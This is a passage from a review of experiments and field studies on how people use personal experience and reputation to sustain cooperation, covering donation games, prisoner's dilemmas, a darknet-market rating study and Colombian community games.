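Knowing either a partner's last action or the average payoff closed only about a fifth of the gap. Only the increase from knowing the average payoff was statistically significant.

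Regular partners cooperated three times as often as strangers with reputations, although by the formulas for generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring, players could have sustained cooperation equally well in both situations. With these payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round, players must forgive 1 − 10/(0.9 × 20), or about 44%, of refusals. This share is the same whether Ana responds to what her regular partner last did to her or to what a new partner last did to somebody else.

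The difference emerged only as people played. In the first round, 43% to 52% of players cooperated in each of the four conditions. Duffy and Ochs also switched some groups from fixed to changing partners halfway through, without giving the players any information about each other. Cooperation dropped immediately, and it rose just as readily when they made the opposite switch. Cooperation therefore depended on how people met rather than on who was in the group or what they were used to.

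Another part of the experiment suggests why cooperation among strangers breaks down. Before a single round with a random partner, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 participants how many of the other 13 people in their session would have to cooperate before they would too. Two thirds were willing to cooperate if enough others did, and the median number they required was eight. But only two to five people per session cooperated in that round. That was too few for many of the willing participants, which gave them good reason to stop cooperating.

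### Groups of four

Camera and Casari found far more cooperation among anonymous players. In their experiment, 160 Purdue University students played in groups of four, with new random pairs each round and a 95% chance of another round. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 10 each, while a lone defector earned 30 and a lone cooperator 5. This is again a donation game with a fixed payment, but the benefit of helping is four times its cost instead of twice.

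| What players knew | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Only what happened in their own games | 59.5% |
| Everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| Everyone's choices, linked to identities | 81.5% |

News about the group raised cooperation only when players could connect it to particular people, and then by about 22 percentage points. Anonymous players also cooperated more, 74.2% of the time, when they could give up 5 points to take 10 from their partner, so a record of past behavior is not the only way to deter defection.

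It is unclear how much of the increase from names is due to reputation. With identities, Ana can see how Ben has treated others, but she can also recognize him and remember how he treated *her*. In a group of four, she meets him in one round out of three, or about six more times on average. Camera and Casari's players mostly reacted to how a partner had treated them, so direct reciprocity may explain much of the increase.

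Small groups also help explain why people without any information about their partners cooperated so much more here than in Duffy and Ochs's experiment. When Camera and Casari ran that version with groups of 14, cooperation was only 23.6%. Yet Duffy and Ochs saw 14.9% cooperation in groups of six, which was not significantly more than in their groups of 14. Camera and Casari therefore also point to their more generous payoffs and longer games. Their players had more to lose if cooperation broke down, because the benefit was four times the cost and they could expect 19 further rounds instead of 9.

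### Rewarding a good name and earning one

Where visible records raise cooperation, people may be using them in two ways. Ana may help Ben because he has helped others, or because she wants her own next partner to see that she helped. In a 2006 experiment, Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram showed donors how often a recipient had helped in up to six earlier decisions. Engelmann and Fischbacher write in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* that many of these donors considered the recipient's record, but a substantial number also considered their own. Everyone outside a control group had a visible record, so helping someone with a good record could always serve both purposes.

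Engelmann and Fischbacher separated the two by making only half of the records visible at any time. Their 80 participants in Zurich played a donation game for 80 rounds in groups of 16, with c = 6 and b = 15 points. Each participant's last five decisions as a donor were visible to others either in the first 40 rounds or in the last 40. Donors helped at these rates:

| | Recipient's record is visible | Recipient's record is hidden |
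|---|---|---|
| **Donor's own record is visible** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's own record is hidden** | 37% | 32% |

Donors with hidden records could not earn a good reputation, but they still helped people with good records more often than people with bad ones. Some people therefore reward a good reputation without expecting anything in return. The rates of help for visible and hidden recipients differed by only 5 percentage points on average, because donors helped some visible recipients more and others less. Donors helped 37 points more often when their own records were visible, whether or not they could see the recipient's record.

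Many participants were about as helpful as they needed to be, like the occasional cheat under the tolerant rule. Helping four times out of five was the most profitable choice in all five sessions, with an average net return of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for helping every time. Four was also the most common visible score, while zero was the most common hidden score.

A quarter of the participants helped only when their record was visible. Participants who helped much more when their record was visible, and did not favour recipients with good records, earned 23% more than their session's average. Those who favoured recipients with good records, and whose helping depended little on visibility, earned 31% less than average. Strategic helpers thus profit from people who reward good records, and could replace them if higher-earning strategies spread as they do in evolutionary models.

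### Why records help more in some games than in others

Visible records made a large difference in the trading and helping experiments but a small one in Duffy and Ochs's prisoner's dilemma. Participants knew when the trading and helping games would end, but Duffy and Ochs's players did not know when theirs would. This cannot explain the different results, because a known final round should make cooperation harder.

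The length of the record may have mattered. Buyers saw everything a seller had done, and donors saw up to five decisions. Duffy and Ochs's players saw only the last action or an average payoff from the last game, which is weak evidence of a person's character.

The games also differ in what happens to people who refuse to deal with a cheat. In the market, only sellers have records, so Ana can refuse to buy from Ben without harming her reputation. Duffy and Ochs's game has the same flaw as image scoring, because if Ana refuses Ben, her next partner sees only that she refused. The average payoff gives a little more context, since a payoff of 10 cents means that Ben refused too, but it does not show who was at fault. Players cooperated no more when they knew the average payoff than when they knew the last action.

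The helping experiment has the same problem in a milder form, because an occasional refusal does little harm to a donor's good record. Even so, donors whose own records were visible distinguished less between recipients with good and bad records than donors whose records were hidden. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's statistical model, the recipient's record had about a third less influence on donors with visible records. Concern for their own reputations made these donors less willing to refuse help to recipients with bad records.

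Duffy, Xie and Lee (2013), in *Social norms, information, and trust among strangers*, used a game closer to market exchange, in which anonymous strangers met in random pairs and one decided whether to trust the other. Being able to pay for information about a partner's past helped these strangers establish cooperation. But in Camera and Casari's (2018) *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, members of anonymous groups who could pay to look up a partner's conduct or to create a public record of it cooperated no more than groups without these options, even though they used both. Camera and Casari conclude that information about past conduct is not enough by itself to help people coordinate on cooperation.

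Experimenters could test how much context matters by telling players whom Ana refused and what that person had done before, while keeping the payoffs and the matching the same. This information might not help much, because in the experiment with a secretly planted defector, people often punished even refusals they could see were justified.

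## Which source people follow when they have both

Most of these experiments gave participants only one way to judge a partner. Camera and Casari's groups of four had both experience and reputation, but the results could not show how much each mattered. To find out, an experimenter has to offer the two separately and record what each person looks at.

### Buying a partner's record

Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013), in *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, studied this choice by putting a price on both sources. Their participants were 180 students in Amsterdam and Groningen, who took part in 15 sessions of 12. In each period, a computer paired the participants at random and made one member of each pair the donor, who could give up 150 points so that the other received 250. Each session lasted at least 100 periods, after which another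 period followed with probability 0.9.

Before deciding, donors could pay 5 points to learn how the recipient had treated them, 5 points to learn how the recipient had treated everyone else, or 10 points for both. They saw only how many times the recipient had helped and refused, not the order. Participants could not recognize each other, so they had to pay even for their own history with a partner.

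Each of three treatments had five sessions:

| Treatment | Decisions towards the donor | Decisions towards others |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Last 6 | Last 6 |
| Noise | Last 6 | Last 6, with one of them reversed |
| Asymmetric | Last 2 | Last 20 |

Donors rarely had six decisions that a given partner had made about them. There are 11 possible partners, and each is the donor only half of the time, so a given partner makes a decision about Ana once in 22 periods on average. After 50 periods she has seen about two such decisions, and she would need about 132 periods to see six. The same partner makes six decisions about other people in about 13 periods. The asymmetric treatment removes this difference in how far back the two records go, because a partner takes about 44 periods to make either two decisions about Ana or twenty about others.

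Donors bought information before 49% of their decisions. Requests for reputation increased until about period 40 and then fell. Requests for experience started lower, because nobody had any yet, and increased until about period 60. The next table shows reputation's share of all requests, calculated from a regression in the supplement to *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*.

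| Treatment | Period 10 | Period 50 | Period 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| Noise | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| Asymmetric | 80% | 59% | 54% |

Participants chose direct experience more often as they gained it. They requested less reputation information when it was unreliable and more when more was available. Even so, late in the asymmetric sessions, nearly half of the requests were for two decisions towards the donor, although the same 5 points would have bought twenty decisions towards others.

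The effect of noise is less certain than it appears in the table. It is clear when all requests in a session are pooled, but once Molleman allowed for differences between individuals, noise had no significant effect on requests for either source. Those differences were large. About half of the participants only ever used one source, so the averages describe a mix of people with different habits more than a typical person who weighs both.

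### When experience and reputation disagree

Among donors who looked at only one source, those who checked how the recipient had treated them were stricter than those who checked how the recipient had treated others. In the baseline sessions, the first group had an estimated one-half chance of helping a recipient who had helped them 50% of the time. The second group had the same chance of helping a recipient who had helped others only 37% of the time. The gap was similar with noise but disappeared in the asymmetric treatment, where both figures were about 54%.

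Molleman and colleagues also conclude that people react more strongly to experience, but this depends on how one measures a record. Donors responded more sharply to experience if the measure is helpful decisions minus refusals, and more sharply to reputation if it is the share of decisions that were helpful. Experience usually consisted of only a few decisions, so a single refusal changed the share a great deal.

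Donors bought both kinds of information in only about 740 of 9,180 decisions. In these cases, a good record of either kind made help more likely. Between a partner who had never helped and one who always had, the log-odds of help rose by an estimated 4.6 for experience and 3.8 for reputation. The difference is about one standard error, so the two sources had roughly equal weight on average.

The regression also has an interaction term of −3.9, so the effect of reputation shrinks by 3.9 as the partner's treatment of the donor goes from never helping to always helping. Ben's reputation matters a lot to Ana if he has always refused her, but little if he has always helped her. Likewise, her experience with him matters less when his reputation is good.

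If the two sources are substitutes, the interaction should be negative, because one good record then has much of the effect of two. If people helped only when both records were good, a good reputation would matter more after a good experience, and the interaction would be positive. Molleman and colleagues point out that a ceiling may explain part of the effect, because partners with a good record towards the donor already got help most of the time, which left little room for a good reputation to increase it.

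Conflicts between the two sources were rare. When the recipient had mostly helped the donor but mostly refused others, donors helped in 41 cases and refused in 18. When the recipient had mostly refused the donor but mostly helped others, donors helped in 24 cases and refused in 29. Donors followed their own experience in 70 of the 112 cases, or 63%. They helped significantly more often in the first kind of conflict than in the second (p = 0.013), but the test treats all 112 decisions as independent, and some probably came from the same people. The cases also come only from donors who cared enough about both records to pay for them, and they include the noise sessions, where some of the bad reputations were partly false.

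If people can switch between sources, making one of them worse should reduce helping only slightly, and Molleman and colleagues found no significant difference in helping between the treatments. At these payoffs, generous scoring fails when about 20% of observations are wrong. Reversing one report in six came fairly close to that limit, and donors still helped about as often. But five sessions per treatment are too few to rule out large differences. The estimated odds of help in the asymmetric sessions were about 2.5 times those in the baseline sessions, and even that difference was not significant. No treatment removed either source entirely, so the experiment cannot confirm Molleman and colleagues' suggestion that two sources lead to more cooperation than one.

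### A single gift against a good name

Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, tested more forms of reciprocity at once. They recruited 709 people through Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, and each made six decisions about how many of 10 points to give to somebody else, who would receive double that amount. The other people were fictitious, and a computer chose their gifts at random between 0 and 10 so the team could vary each influence separately.

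There were four influences: direct reciprocity, help received from a third person, the presence of observers who could reward the gift, and the recipient's own generosity to others. Each could be absent or take one of two forms, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 conditions. On average, they changed the gift as follows:

| What the participant knew | Change in the gift, in points |
|---|---|
| The recipient could give something back afterwards | +0.51 |
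| One observer could reward the gift | +0.41 |
| Two observers could reward the gift | +0.52 |
| The recipient had given to others | +0.18 for each point given |
| Somebody else had given to the participant | +0.13 for each point received |

Someone who had given a third person all 10 points therefore received about 1.8 points more than someone who had given nothing. In other cases, the recipient had first chosen how much to give the participant. Participants then gave less than they did with no prior contact (the control condition) if they had received 0 to 4 points, and more if they had received 5 or more.

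Melamed and colleagues emphasize that each form of reciprocity persists in the presence of the others, but they report one exception. If the recipient had already had a turn to give to the participant, the recipient's generosity to others made no difference. This agrees with Molleman and colleagues' finding that experience reduces the influence of reputation, but it goes further, because in their earlier experiment a good reputation still helped people who had treated the donor badly.

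The setting may explain this. Molleman's participants used records to decide how to treat someone they would probably meet again. In Melamed's experiment, a participant who responded to a gift had no later dealings with that recipient, so neither record was useful for predicting anything. The result is better evidence of what people feel they owe someone who has given to them than of which source they trust.

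### Reputation at first, experience later

Experience with someone can replace their reputation as a guide once the two have interacted. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* describes a game in which participants played 20 rounds with one counterpart. The counterpart had a good, bad or unknown reputation and played either generously or exploitatively, regardless of that reputation. In the first round, only reputation affected participants' cooperation. Over the whole game, the counterpart's behaviour had a much larger effect than reputation (0.183 against 0.016, on a scale where 1 would mean that a factor explained all the variation not due to other factors).

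Participants still cooperated slightly less with people who had a bad reputation, even when they had up to 19 rounds of evidence of their own. They cooperated about as much with people whose reputation was unknown as with people whose reputation was good, as discriminators do in the simplest models.

Buyers behave similarly in a market where mistakes are expensive. Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten (2020), in *Believe it when you see it*, analysed 6,441 purchases by 2,614 buyers on Abraxas, an anonymous online market for illegal drugs. Buyers could not go to court if a seller cheated them, but they could leave a public rating of up to five stars. For each purchase, the researchers compared the chosen seller with the other sellers who had offered the same type of drug in a similar quantity.

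For their first purchase, buyers preferred sellers with many good ratings and avoided those with many bad ones. After that, their own experience mattered far more than other buyers' ratings. An increase in the buyer's own good purchases from a seller multiplied the odds of choosing that seller by 33.5, while the same increase in other buyers' good ratings, both measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds by only 1.2. About half of later purchases went to a seller the buyer had used before, and fewer than 1% went to one the buyer had rated badly.

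Even for loyal buyers, a good history with a seller counted less the more bad ratings the seller had from others. Molleman and colleagues, by contrast, found that a bad reputation mattered least to donors with good experience. Norbutas and colleagues had predicted the effect they found because sellers on such markets sometimes build up a good name and then disappear with their customers' money. A buyer's own experience is more accurate about the past, but their last good purchase may be a month old, whereas a complaint from yesterday can be the first sign that the seller is about to leave.

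These data don't show why buyers returned to a seller. They may have trusted the seller, liked the product, or wanted to avoid looking for another seller. About a quarter of repeat purchases were for a different type of drug, which suggests that liking the product was not the only reason. Ratings also gave buyers little help in choosing between sellers, because 96% of them were five stars.

### Direct return and third-party reward in four Colombian communities

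Buyers on Abraxas knew each other only by their nicknames, but the 496 participants in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) lived in four rural communities in Colombia and already had opinions of each other. Each participant saw photographs of the other adults in the community and played three games for real money. In the first, they could keep coins or give them to others; in the second, they could take coins that belonged to others; and in the third, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone else's earnings by 4,000. Nobody learned who had done what. Participants also put tokens on the photographs of people they considered especially generous or selfish.

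This produced 53,876 ratings and transfers, but only about 8% of them are gifts, which limits what the data can show about helping. About 77% are coins that people took in the second game, 2% are punishments, and the rest are ratings.

Redhead and colleagues estimated two sorts of correlation, one within pairs of people and one between a person's overall standing and how the community as a whole treated that person:

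| | Coast | Lowland | Highland | Altiplano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 186 | 154 | 45 | 111 |
| **Within pairs** | | | | |
| Ana gives to Ben, and Ben gives to Ana | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ana considers Ben generous, and gives to him | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| **In the whole community** | | | | |
| Many consider Ben generous, and many give to him | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
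| Many consider Ben selfish, and many punish him | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.12* | 0.57 |
| Many consider Ben selfish, and many take from him | −0.09* | 0.04* | 0.36 | −0.16* |

*\* The 89% interval includes zero or only just misses it.*

The first row is the best evidence of direct return. Gifts in the game were secret, so Ben could not have been responding to Ana's gift. The two probably helped each other outside the game, and both gave for that reason. Redhead and colleagues treat the second row as direct reciprocity because Ana acts on her own opinion of Ben, but she may have formed that opinion from what her neighbours told her.

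The evidence for reward and punishment by third parties is mixed. In all four communities, people with a generous reputation received more gifts and had fewer coins taken from them. People with a selfish reputation were more likely to be punished in three communities, and the fourth had too few punishments to tell. But they did not generally have more coins taken from them. A generous reputation did not protect people from punishment, and on the coast, people who had one were somewhat more likely to be punished. People who took coins from many others were not punished more, perhaps because much of the taking is hidden.

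The correlation between a reputation for generosity and receiving gifts does not establish that third parties reward generosity. If Ben has personally helped forty neighbours, many people will consider him generous and many will give to him, although each is only returning a favour. The statistical model separates what is special about a pair from how people treat Ben on average, but this average can still reflect many direct relationships. If the community rewarded generosity in general, people who give to many others should also receive from many. Redhead and colleagues found no reliable correlation of this kind in the games, though poverty complicates the comparison because some poor people received gifts they could not afford to match.

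All the data describe a single period, so they cannot show whether giving or reputation came first. Ana may give to Ben because she thinks he is generous, she may think he is generous because he gives to her, or both may follow from their being cousins. The last is a serious possibility because Redhead and colleagues' estimates do not control for kinship or wealth, and *Bayesian multiplex network models in R using STRAND*, which analyses games of the same type, found that kinship, marriage and friendship are important reasons for people to give to each other. The difference between the 0.70 for mutual gifts and the 0.59 for a reputation for generosity also does not show that direct reciprocity matters more. The first figure compares how two people treat each other and the second compares averages over a community, so they do not measure the relative influence of the two factors on the same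 decision.

Another field study, *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives*, also found mostly direct repayment, in clubs whose members combine their food orders. In an average club, members repaid 60% of the connections directly and within the same order, while indirect repayment was much rarer. Members deal with each other regularly, so one would expect direct reciprocity to be common, but the figure does not show whether they would have relied more on reputation if they had met less often.

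### Whether people follow any of the models' rules

The conflicts in Molleman's experiment are the most useful cases for comparing people with the models, because the rules disagree about them:

| | Good experience, bad reputation | Bad experience, good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Experience only | Help | Refuse |
| Reputation only | Refuse | Help |
| Tolerant rule: refuse only if both are bad | Help | Help |
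| Strict rule: refuse if either is bad | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Share of donors who helped** | **69%** | **45%** |

No single rule fits how people use the two sources. Molleman and colleagues write that cooperation prevails when either personal experience or reputation is positive, which is close to the tolerant rule. But donors with a bad experience refused slightly more often than they helped.

A mixture of rules can fit these results. If every donor followed one of the four rules, the 69% who helped in the first case relied on experience or were tolerant, and the 45% who helped in the second relied on reputation or were tolerant. The difference between these figures means that people who relied on experience outnumbered those who relied on reputation by 24 percentage points. Their sum means that tolerant people outnumbered strict ones by about 15 points. This calculation counts people who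 always help as tolerant and people who never help as strict, so fewer people may have followed the tolerant rule than it suggests.

In a group of 12 people who meet at random, players would follow their own experience in 63% of conflicts, as the donors did, if Schmid and colleagues' receptivity, λ, were about 0.06. People therefore give their own dealings much more weight than they would at λ = 1, where every observed action counts equally. A Bayesian Reciprocator would also have little reason to favor its own dealings, because it treats reliable observations as evidence whoever the recipient was. Ben did not know that he was dealing with Ana unless he paid to look up their history, so his treatment of her was often just another sample of how he treated people.

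People use the two sources in an order similar to Observer Tit-for-Tat, but they still consider reputation after the first meeting. A bad reputation still lowered cooperation slightly across 20 rounds, and complaints from others made loyal buyers less loyal.

Molleman's participants also couldn't tell why a recipient had refused to help, so they couldn't apply standing. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) added this information in *Reputation-based cooperation*, where 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw a recipient's last three decisions towards others. In most groups, they could then choose one of these decisions and see the record of the person the recipient had helped or refused.

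Donors asked mainly about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost 5 points. They usually helped recipients who had refused a selfish person, and helped much less if the refusal had hurt a cooperative one. This is how standing works, whereas people in the experiment with a planted defector often punished justified refusals. Having to ask may make the reason harder to overlook. But the largest share of participants still responded only to what recipients had done. Groups with the extra information did not cooperate significantly more.

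People differ in whether they consult experience or reputation, and in whether they ask for reasons. In the simulations, differences in payoff push agents towards one habit. Nothing in Molleman's sessions did the same, because the use of information had no significant effect on earnings, although people who helped more earned less.

### Past meetings and future meetings

In all 15 of Molleman's sessions, 12 people met at random, so each pair met about nine times. Each person was the donor in about half of these meetings, so the nine meetings are roughly equivalent to four or five games in which both people decide, or a re-meeting probability of about 0.78. By the formulas for generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation at these payoffs if that probability is at least 0.6. Reputation requires at least 0.12 if it is accurate and 0.36 if one report in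 six is wrong. Either source could therefore sustain cooperation in every treatment, so the experiment did not test what people do when only one of them can.

The growing demand for experience during a session does not fill this gap. As the periods passed, participants had more past meetings with each partner but fewer future ones. Past meetings provide information, but the re-meeting probability in the models concerns future meetings, which provide the reason to cooperate. People consult their experience once they have it, but that is little evidence that they would value it more if they expected to meet a partner more often.

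The other studies have the same limitation. Melamed's participants made isolated decisions, the game with good and bad reputations always lasted 20 rounds, and buyers on Abraxas decided for themselves how often to return. Redhead and colleagues did not measure how often each pair met. Changing group size would separate the two influences. Molleman's sessions averaged 102 periods, and over that many periods two people would meet about 34 times in a group of four but only about twice in a group of 48. If people behave like the players in Schmid and colleagues' simulations, they should rely on experience in small groups and turn to reputation as the groups grow, even when they have seen the same number of decisions of each kind.
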